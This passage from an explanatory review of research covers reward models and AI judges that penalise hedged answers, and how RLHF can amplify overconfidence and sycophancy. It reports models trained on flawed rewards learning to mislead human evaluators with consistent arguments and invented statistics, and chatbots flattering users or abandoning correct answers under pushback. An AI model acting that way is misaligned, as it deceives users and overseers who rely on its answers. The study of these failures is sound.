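Length might explain part of the penalty, because the hedge adds seven words to a very short answer. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer models gave lower scores to long correct solutions. But OpenAssistant's model gave higher scores to long solutions and still penalised hedges, so length can't be the whole explanation. Adding seven neutral words to the plain answer would show how much of the penalty comes from length.

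Fein and colleagues also repeated the test of confidence scores with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", measuring whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.27 for AllenAI's model, but only 0.07 for the smallest Skywork model and zero for OpenAssistant's. The first two models therefore favoured high confidence somewhat more when it was justified. Yet Skywork-Llama-8B almost always penalised the verbal hedge, so a reward model's treatment of confidence labels is a poor guide to how it will treat "I'm not entirely sure".

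### Is it rational to penalise a hedge?

A rater or reward model that can't check an answer could reasonably score it lower for hedging, because hedged answers are more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine chatbots in 2023, 32% of the answers with hedges were correct, compared with 53% of those with expressions of certainty.

These figures also suggest how much weight the clue deserves. The odds that a hedged answer was correct were 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, and the odds for a strengthened one were 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. A hedge therefore multiplied the odds by

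$$\frac{0.47}{1.13} \approx 0.42$$

Suppose a judge thinks one of two answers has a 90% chance of being the right one, or odds of 9 to 1. A hedge on that answer would lower the odds to about 3.8 to 1, or 79%, so the judge should still choose it. The hedge should change the decision only if the judge was less than about 71% sure to begin with. This estimate is rough because it treats plain answers like strengthened ones and relies on chatbots from 2023, but it shows that a reasonable penalty would mostly affect close calls.

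The defence explains why a plain correct answer should beat a hedged one, as the ideal ordering also requires. It can explain why raters chose hedged texts slightly less often, if those texts contained more mistakes. It can even justify a reward model's choice of a plain wrong answer over a hedged right one, provided the model could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

But it can't justify scoring a plain wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. The two make the same claim, so the hedged version is no less accurate. It also gives the reader the kind of warning that helped people in the experiment with eight medical questions, so a reward model that penalises the warning makes answers worse for the reader.

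The results for Skywork-Qwen-8B on MMLU suggest that failing to recognise wrong answers doesn't fully explain this mistake. A reward model that can't detect that "Sydney" is wrong may treat the hedge as evidence against the answer. But Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one on 56% of the questions, so it must have had some basis for favouring the right answer that outweighed the hedge. It scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one on only 6% of questions. On roughly half of the questions, then, it distinguished the right answer from the wrong one but still scored the wrong answer higher without the hedge.

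Fein and colleagues provide another check by separating the questions that each reward model ranked correctly from those it got wrong. When a model has mistakenly scored the right answer below a wrong one, it has in effect judged the right answer to be the weaker candidate. It should then score that answer higher with a hedge. On MMLU, this is how often each model scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version:

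| Reward model | Questions it ranked correctly | Questions it ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 64% | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5% | 95% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8% | 99% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 96% | 82% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7% | 99% |

For the Skywork models, the penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. AllenAI's model distinguished more between the two cases. On PlausibleQA it came close to the ideal, favouring the plain version 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 24% when it hadn't. So a reward model can learn to penalise hedges selectively, but most of these models had learned something closer to a general rule against them.

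Fein and colleagues suppressed most of the penalty inside the models, and the models' average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. If the penalty were useful evidence about quality, accuracy should have fallen. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons of identical answers, because few of the answers in that test may have depended on a hedge.

The defence has a further problem, even when the penalty is a fair way to judge existing text. Hedges are informative because chatbots use them more often when they are wrong, but a chatbot can avoid the penalty by dropping the hedge without getting any more answers right. Rewarding confidence would therefore make it a worse indicator of accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 14% of answers had hedges and 20% had strengtheners. If every hedge became a strengthener and the answers stayed the same, the accuracy of the confident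 answers would fall from 53% to about 44%.

### AI judges with the correct answer in front of them

Developers now use AI models as well as people to compare answers, so a bias against hedges could enter preference data without any human rater. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark to test for this bias. GPT-4o added hedges or strengtheners to chatbot answers, and people checked that the results sounded natural. Five AI models then judged the answers.

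In one part of the benchmark, the judge saw a question, a correct reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot was right. A hedge should make no difference to this task, because the judge can compare the two answers. The rational defence has no force here. The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 answers from GPT-4 that human annotators had marked as correct:

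| AI judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| Llama-3-70B | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained a hedge, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more. The larger Llama model was much less affected than the smaller one, but GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, wrongly rejected about a quarter of the hedged answers. Most judges also accepted somewhat fewer answers with strengtheners, so answers with neither did best again.

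In the other part of the benchmark, the judges picked the correct answer from a pair without a reference answer. GPT-4o did much better on this task, with its accuracy falling only from 93% to 88% when the correct answer had a hedge and the wrong one was plain. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93% to 86%, so its tolerance of hedges did not carry over to this task. Llama-3-8B fell from 77% to 47%, so it chose the plain wrong answer more often than the hedged correct one.

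The bias can also change which chatbot appears to be better. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 59% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 23%. A developer who relied on this judge could mistake added caution for a decline in quality.

Human judges did not show the same bias. Nine people, three for each version, checked 100 answers against the reference. They were 87.3% accurate with plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges. The sample is small, but it suggests that the raters in the preference data might also have ignored hedges if they had been checking facts against a correct answer. Preference raters instead choose the better of two answers, and most do so without an answer key.

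All five AI judges date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger models. The results show that this kind of judge can add its own bias, but not how large that bias is today.

### No direct test on health answers

No published test seems to give a reward model the same health answer with and without a hedge. MMLU includes medical subjects, but Fein and colleagues report a single result for all 57 subjects, so their figures can't show whether the reward models treated medicine differently. Leng and colleagues used MMLU's professional medicine questions only to test chatbots after training, and combined the results with those for law, accounting and teaching.

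Two medical studies from 2026 address closely related questions. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests models that score each step in medical reasoning, and one of its categories is called "confidence invariance". But scoring reasoning steps differs from scoring a whole answer to a patient, which may have to express doubt and give advice.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models acquire harmful preferences, controls for hedging. In its 1,000 pairs of medical answers, the chosen answers contained an average of 5.76 hedge words and the rejected ones 5.85, so hedging could hardly explain what the model learned. In a separate control set, the chosen answers averaged 6.05 hedge words and the rejected ones 4.43. The paper suggests that this imbalance may be why the control model still favoured harmful answers 9.5% of the time, since the harmful answers in the final test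 also contained more hedges. The study did not test this explanation directly, but if it is correct, reward models can learn to favour hedges as well as penalise them, depending on the data.

The general results are a poor guide to how reward models would score health answers. AllenAI's model favoured hedged wrong answers on 6% of maths problems and 63% of PlausibleQA questions, and the rate for medical questions could fall inside or outside that range. Raters may also have rewarded caution more often in medical conversations than in trivia, so reward models could penalise a hedge about chest pain less than one about a capital city.

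The ideal ordering also doesn't fit health questions well. It ranks a plain correct answer above a hedged one, which makes sense when someone asks for the capital of Australia. But when someone asks about a headache, "stress is causing it" may turn out to be correct even though nobody could have known that from a message, so the safety-netted answer is better. A reward model that followed the ordering perfectly would still score the plain answer at least as high.

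A useful health test would therefore need more than correct and incorrect answers. Doctors would first have to judge how much certainty the facts in each question supported. Researchers could then compare the scores for a plain answer, one that adds only "I'm not sure, but", and one with safety-netting, keeping the diagnosis the same and the length as similar as possible. The test needs the safety-netted answer because every hedge in these experiments was a short phrase, and a reward model that penalises "I'm not entirely sure" might still score safety-netting highly.

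## Does reinforcement learning enlarge the bias?

In theory, a chatbot trained on a reward model can learn to follow a slight rater preference almost every time. Experiments show that models often become more confident during post-training, the stages that follow training on a large body of raw text. It is much less clear how much of this increase comes from raters' dislike of hedges, because models also become overconfident in training that uses no raters.

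### From a slight preference to a strong habit

With its penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF aims to maximise the following, in the notation of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on biases in reward models:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{average of } \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, where $r(y)$ is the reward, must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

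$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a smaller $\beta$ makes that growth steeper.

Suppose raters compare two answers about a headache that differ only in a hedge, and 55% of them choose the plain one. This is close to the split that Zhou and colleagues found in general preference data. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the chatbot hedged half the time to begin with, its odds of hedging after training are

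$$\frac{\text{hedged}}{\text{plain}} = e^{-0.20/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows the result for several values of $\beta$. For comparison, the last column uses the choices from the British video experiment, in which 71 of 111 people preferred the doctor who expressed more uncertainty.

| $\beta$ | Hedged answers if 45% of raters prefer them | Uncertain answers if 64% of raters prefer them |
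|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 2% | over 99.9% |

At $\beta = 1$, the chatbot hedges as often as raters prefer it to. At lower values, it exaggerates the majority's preference, whichever way the majority leans. If patients prefer a doctor who explains the doubt, the same training could produce a chatbot that almost always explains it.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a study of whether models' confidence reveals their errors, set $\beta$ to only 0.05 when training a model directly on preference pairs, a method that in theory has the same optimum as reinforcement learning. However, settings from different systems aren't directly comparable, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

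Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because averaging over many raters cancels random errors but not a bias the raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about raters whose judgment shifts under stress. They propose it as a hypothesis to test and do not measure the effect in a real system.

### What the example assumes

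The calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in the hedge, that the same 55% preference holds for every question, that the reward model learns it exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training only approximates that optimum, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) acknowledge about their own version of this analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Stopping early would produce a smaller change. But a reward model can also exaggerate raters' preferences. If the gap were 5.89 points, as it was for OpenAssistant's model on unfinished replies, hedging would fall from 50% to 0.3% even at $\beta = 1$.

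The result also depends on how often the model hedged before this training. A model that hedged in 1% of its answers would hedge in 0.8% of them after training at $\beta = 1$, even though 45% of raters preferred the hedge. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes more generally how the trained model inherits the starting model's imbalance, so it can fail to reflect a large minority's preferences even when the reward model is accurate. Some of a chatbot's tendency not to hedge may therefore date from before any rater saw its answers.

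Hedged answers also vary in quality, and this can reverse the result. Shapira and colleagues show that when training pressure is weak, the average reward of each kind of answer determines which becomes more common. When the pressure is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can determine it instead. Suppose every plain answer scores 0.2, while nine in ten hedged answers are bare hedges that score 0 and the tenth gives excellent safety-netting and scores 1. The hedged answers have the lower average, 0.1, so under weak pressure ($\beta = 10$) their share falls slightly, from 50% to 49.8%. Under strong pressure ($\beta = 0.1$) it rises to 99.7%, nearly all of it safety-netting. Strong optimisation therefore need not remove doubt from health answers, and it would favour doubt that came with good advice if the reward model scored that combination highly.

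### Choosing the best of several drafts

Best-of-N sampling, which shows the user the highest-scoring of several drafts, has a similar effect without changing the model. Suppose a chatbot writes four drafts, each with a 50% chance of containing a hedge, and the reward model always scores hedged drafts slightly lower than unhedged ones. The user sees a hedge only if all four drafts contain one, and the chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With eight drafts, it is about 0.4%.

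The 6% figure is an extreme case because drafts also differ in content, and those differences will often affect the score more than a gap of 0.20. If the rest of the score is normally distributed across drafts with a standard deviation of one point, the chosen draft contains a hedge about 45% of the time with four drafts, and still about 37% of the time with 100.

Under the RLHF formula, a slight bias that rarely changes the choice between two drafts can still greatly change how often a model hedges. Other differences in quality cancel out of the odds as long as they are spread in the same way over hedged and plain answers, so a model trained to the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would still hedge only 12% of the time.

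Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on agreement with users' false beliefs. The direction of the reward gap predicted whether best-of-N selection increased or decreased that agreement. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on hedges.

### What changed after preference training

Zhou and colleagues compared the same models before and after RLHF. They asked each version multiple-choice questions and, in most of the prompts, told it to express its certainty. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained to imitate example answers both used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, but the study compared the base model only with a version that had both imitation training and RLHF, so it can't separate their effects.

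The reversal fits the preference data, in which texts with strengtheners beat hedged texts slightly more often than they lost. A trained model would therefore lean towards a strengthener when a prompt requires it to state its certainty. But the chatbots in the study rarely used any epistemic marker without such a prompt, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations. The models also date from 2023 or earlier.

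Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, two models gave a wide range of scores before preference training and mostly high scores after it.

Their results for calibration are less consistent. The paper reports that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but its table shows calibration error falling in nine of 12 comparisons for Llama-3-8B, one of the two models tested in detail. For the other, Mistral-7B, most changes were small and went in both directions. Llama's error fell mainly because its answers improved. A model that gives 93% confidence for every answer becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right, even if it never expresses doubt.

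A further comparison in the same table is more revealing. The researchers repeated the training with an instruction to state confidence added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model could score those statements too. They did this once with the ordinary reward model and once with a version that they had corrected for its bias towards high confidence. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without step-by-step reasoning:

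| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 93% |
| RLHF, no confidence scores in training | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 94% |
| RLHF with confidence scores, ordinary reward model | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 99.7% |
| RLHF with confidence scores, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 89% |

The last column estimates average confidence by adding the calibration error to the accuracy, which assumes the model was overconfident at every level. By that estimate, ordinary RLHF barely changed a model that was already far too confident. Once the reward model could score the confidence statements, the chatbot claimed near-certainty about almost everything. Its scores also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, since a correct answer had the higher score only 51% of the time, which is about chance. The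 last two rows differ only in the reward model, so they are good evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence, at least when confidence is stated as a number at the end of the answer.

### Newer models, measured by probability

Studies from 2026 mostly measure confidence by the probabilities a model assigns to its words, not by the confidence it states. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested every training stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They asked it 22,267 factual questions, required it to reply with only a name, and counted an answer as confident if its average word probability was at least 95%.

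| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After imitating example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| After training on preference pairs | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

The model became confident about many more right answers, but its confident errors grew faster in number. They quadrupled when the model learned to imitate examples, the largest proportional increase of any stage. Preference training later added 363, the largest absolute increase. The final stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify, added another 231. Raters' preference for confident answers can't have directly caused the increases in the first and last of these stages.

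The paper's exact numbers should be treated with caution, because its tables give between 23 and 63 confident errors for the same base model. Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the overconfidence in trained models to changes in the models themselves rather than to the chat format, which seems too simple. For another model, Llama-3-8B, removing the chat format cut confident errors from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model. By that count, the format accounted for about 85% of the increase. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related effect, in which chatbots are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies it.

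Reinforcement learning doesn't affect every measure of confidence the same way. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared models that reason step by step. The one trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but its confidence afterwards was the best guide to which finished answers to accept. The confidence a chatbot states can also differ from its word probabilities, and research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated. A rise in those probabilities is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will drop "I'm not sure" from its answers.

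These newer studies also found overconfidence in more recent models, but they didn't repeat Zhou and colleagues' comparison of hedges. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters where the papers give a size, and none of the studies focused on patients' questions.

### Wrong answers that convinced more people

Preference training can make a model mislead people even if it removes no hedges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave a Llama 2 model questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, all experienced readers, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the passage. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program worked.

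For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare pairs of chatbot answers. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed two simple tests, which imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted far more of the wrong answers afterwards:

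| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the change. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

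Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, with better-chosen quotations and more believable invented statistics. In one printed example, both versions begin "I think Answer B is right", so a dropped hedge does not explain why the later one was more convincing. A health chatbot could also keep saying "I think" while giving better-sounding reasons for a wrong diagnosis, and counting its hedges would not reveal the change.

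The researchers also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning in general. The experiment used small models and tight time limits, and it did not involve medicine. Its evaluators could search the passage for the answer, but a patient with a headache has no such text to check.

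### Overconfidence without raters

Test scoring offers a simple alternative explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that never answers "I don't know" will score higher. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour guessing even if every rater likes honesty.

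This argument explains why a model answers when it doesn't know, but not why the answer sounds certain. A fair marker would give "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" the full point. Exam scoring would discourage that hedge only if the marker penalised it, as some AI judges do.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace the errors themselves to pretraining, the stage before RLHF. A model learns from raw text at that stage, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they calculate that the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also note that RLHF has reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. RLHF could therefore make a chatbot's health answers more accurate on the whole while making the remaining mistakes sound more confident.

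Imitating confident text is another possible cause. Imitation training raises the probability of each example answer, whether or not the model knows the fact. If most of the examples are unhedged, the model may learn to answer without hedging even when it has to guess. Tülu 3's results fit this account, but other results don't. The GPT-3 version that had only imitated examples still hedged more than it used strengtheners, and *Know When You're Wrong* found that imitation gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, well-calibrated confidence. The results may differ because Qwen learned from correct answers to the kinds of question in the test, while Tülu learned from a broad mixture of 940,000 examples. Imitation may produce overconfidence mainly when the examples go beyond what the model knows.

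In the same study, Qwen's calibration also got worse when it was trained on preference pairs made from the same data. No person compared the answers in these pairs. The preferred answer was the training label, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for maths and trivia questions, a blank. A pair with a blank trains a model to give an answer, but not how sure to sound. Training on preference pairs can therefore harm calibration even when the pairs don't reflect any human dislike of hedging.

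Rewards based only on correctness can also increase overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for right answers. The model solved more problems, but its average confidence rose and a measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is the same whether the model falsely claims to be 99% sure or honestly states 60%. Such a reward doesn't discourage overconfidence, whereas a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores encourages it.

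### How much training still depends on preferences

These other causes matter more if developers now rely less on human ratings. Tan and colleagues write that much of the research on reinforcement learning for language models has focused on rewards that a program can verify. In Tülu 3, preference training is the second of three stages. But research papers and open models may not reflect how the leading commercial chatbots are trained, since their developers don't publish how much they rely on human ratings compared with other rewards.

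The balance probably also differs by subject. A program can mark a maths answer or a multiple-choice medical question, but it can't easily check whether a reply to someone with a week-long headache conveys the right amount of doubt, so developers still need a person or an AI model to judge which reply is better. A slight dislike of hedges would grow in the same way with either judge.

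## Is a taste for confidence the same thing as sycophancy?

Raters' preferences might explain both why a chatbot sounds too sure and why it agrees with users who are wrong. The second fault is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user when the facts call for correction or qualification. Evidence about sycophancy is not necessarily evidence about overconfidence, because a chatbot can be overconfident even when the user has expressed no view to agree with.

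### Three bad answers about a headache

Suppose two people describe the same week-long headache. One adds that it must be stress, and the other that it must be a tumour. Three chatbots might reply as follows:

| Chatbot | Reply to "It must be stress" | Reply to "It must be a tumour" |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | "It is stress." | "It is stress." |
| Sycophantic and firm | "Yes, it is stress." | "Yes, you need a scan today." |
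| Sycophantic and hedged | "It could well be stress." | "It could well be a tumour." |

The first chatbot ignores both opinions but claims more than anyone could know from a message. The second is both overconfident and sycophantic, because it gives firm reassurance to the person who wants it. The third hedges every time but is still sycophantic, because its hedges always allow for whatever the user already believes.

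A chatbot can also begin with a firm, correct answer and drop it when challenged. Sharma and colleagues tested this on five chatbots from 2023 by replying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its first answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, on 86%. Accuracy fell overall, and it fell similarly among answers in which the chatbot had claimed at least 95% confidence.

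The two faults therefore need different tests. Researchers detect sycophancy by keeping the symptoms the same, changing the user's opinion and checking whether the answer changes. They detect overconfidence by comparing stated confidence with accuracy over many answers.

Some of the confusion comes from how broadly sycophancy is defined. Sharma and colleagues define it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Under that definition, a chatbot that drops its hedges because raters dislike them would count as sycophantic, even if nobody had told it what they believed. The narrower meaning, agreeing with what users already believe, is more useful here because it separates wanting a firm answer from wanting agreement.

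### How confidence can hide sycophancy

A very confident model may look less sycophantic than it is. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. They measure firmness as the model's lead, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its own answer and the user's. The push is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead, and the model can switch to the user's answer only if

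$$\text{push} \ge \text{lead}$$

Suppose one model gives stress a probability of 80% and a tumour 10%. Measured as the log of the ratio, stress leads by ln 8, or about 2.1. Another model gives them 50% and 25%, a lead of ln 2, or about 0.7. If a user's saying "I think it's a tumour" reduces each lead by 1, only the second model changes its answer, although the claim moved both equally. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more resistant when it was only more confident.

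Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training after the base stage made the models firmer but also more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected in conversation. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models changed firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A chatbot's confidence in its first reply therefore poorly predicts whether it will keep that answer when a user objects.

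A model's confidence can also change during a conversation for reasons unrelated to the user's beliefs. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) studies changes caused by the model's own earlier answers, using follow-up questions that neither support nor challenge those answers.

Sycophancy may still contribute to poorly calibrated confidence. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Its confidence on separate exam questions then needed a larger statistical correction than the confidence of the original model or of a model given neutral training.

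### Both tastes in the same ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for both tastes in 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair showed more of each of 23 features. They included agreement with the user's beliefs and an authoritative style, meaning confident or forceful wording that may lack nuance. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of winning:

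$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight, estimated from the data. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference computed from human-readable features.

The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices left out when it was fitted, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but an authoritative style predicted choices better in some of the checks that left out part of the data or one of the features. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so each preference was roughly as weak as the dislike of hedges in other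 preference data.

The researchers next optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2. Choosing the best of up to 32 drafts made the chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat the poem mistake and to praise arguments the user liked. The chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

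However, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic drafts when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation it scored.

A further experiment used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that celery juice can cure autoimmune disorders. In each prompt, a user stated one misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each agreeable answer with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

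This experiment may measure the effect of persuasive writing more than the effect of flattery. The crowdworkers judged replies to somebody else's belief, so those who chose the falsehood probably found it convincing rather than enjoyed being agreed with. The researchers also made the falsehoods unusually persuasive by using a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 drafts. The result resembles the finding that people miss errors in assertive text, with the added problem that the error matches what the user already believes.

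### When the user is right

People may prefer an agreeable answer because the user's claim is correct. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. An AI grader first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then rated the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader's verdict on whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

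They analysed three preference datasets: HH-RLHF, which also supplied Sharma's 15,000 pairs; Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
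|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

The overall margins are small, partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this advantage came from cases where the user was right. Sharma's formula accounted for this only indirectly, through GPT-4's judgment of which answer was more truthful.

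Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreeable answers most strongly when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. A reward model trained on those votes would probably score agreement highly even when the user was wrong. From votes on valid claims, it could also learn to reward agreement instead of accuracy.

In the two older datasets, as the stakes rose, the advantage of agreeable answers doubled in Chatbot Arena but almost disappeared in HH-RLHF. Health questions often have high stakes, so it matters which raters patients resemble. They seem closer to Chatbot Arena's voters, who are real users, than to HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who chose as if they had written the requests. This is concerning, but the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues report no separate result for health.

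The grades also measured only how far each answer agreed with the user. Agreeable and challenging answers can both be hedged or overconfident, so these margins can't show whether raters favoured certainty.

### AI judges and remembered profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge's instructions could encourage sycophancy. They picked 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Another AI model then wrote marking instructions for each value. For "social harmony", it instructed the judge to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

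The researchers trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original instructions and 36.9% with the opposite ones, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 at step 10. But the researchers had chosen the values for their likely effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

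User profiles had a larger effect and required no further training. The researchers gave 14 chatbots a message containing a doubtful claim, with or without a paragraph describing the person who made it. Placing that person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, while a long conversation about science and maths reduced agreement by 1.5 points.

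The profile effect was almost the same for medium-stakes and high-stakes claims. A health chatbot that remembers a patient's distrust of medication could therefore become more likely to endorse a decision to stop taking it, even if its reward model never changed. But the experiment used synthetic profiles, and real chatbots may store less detail or place it further from the question, which weakened the effect.

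### Patients who keep pushing

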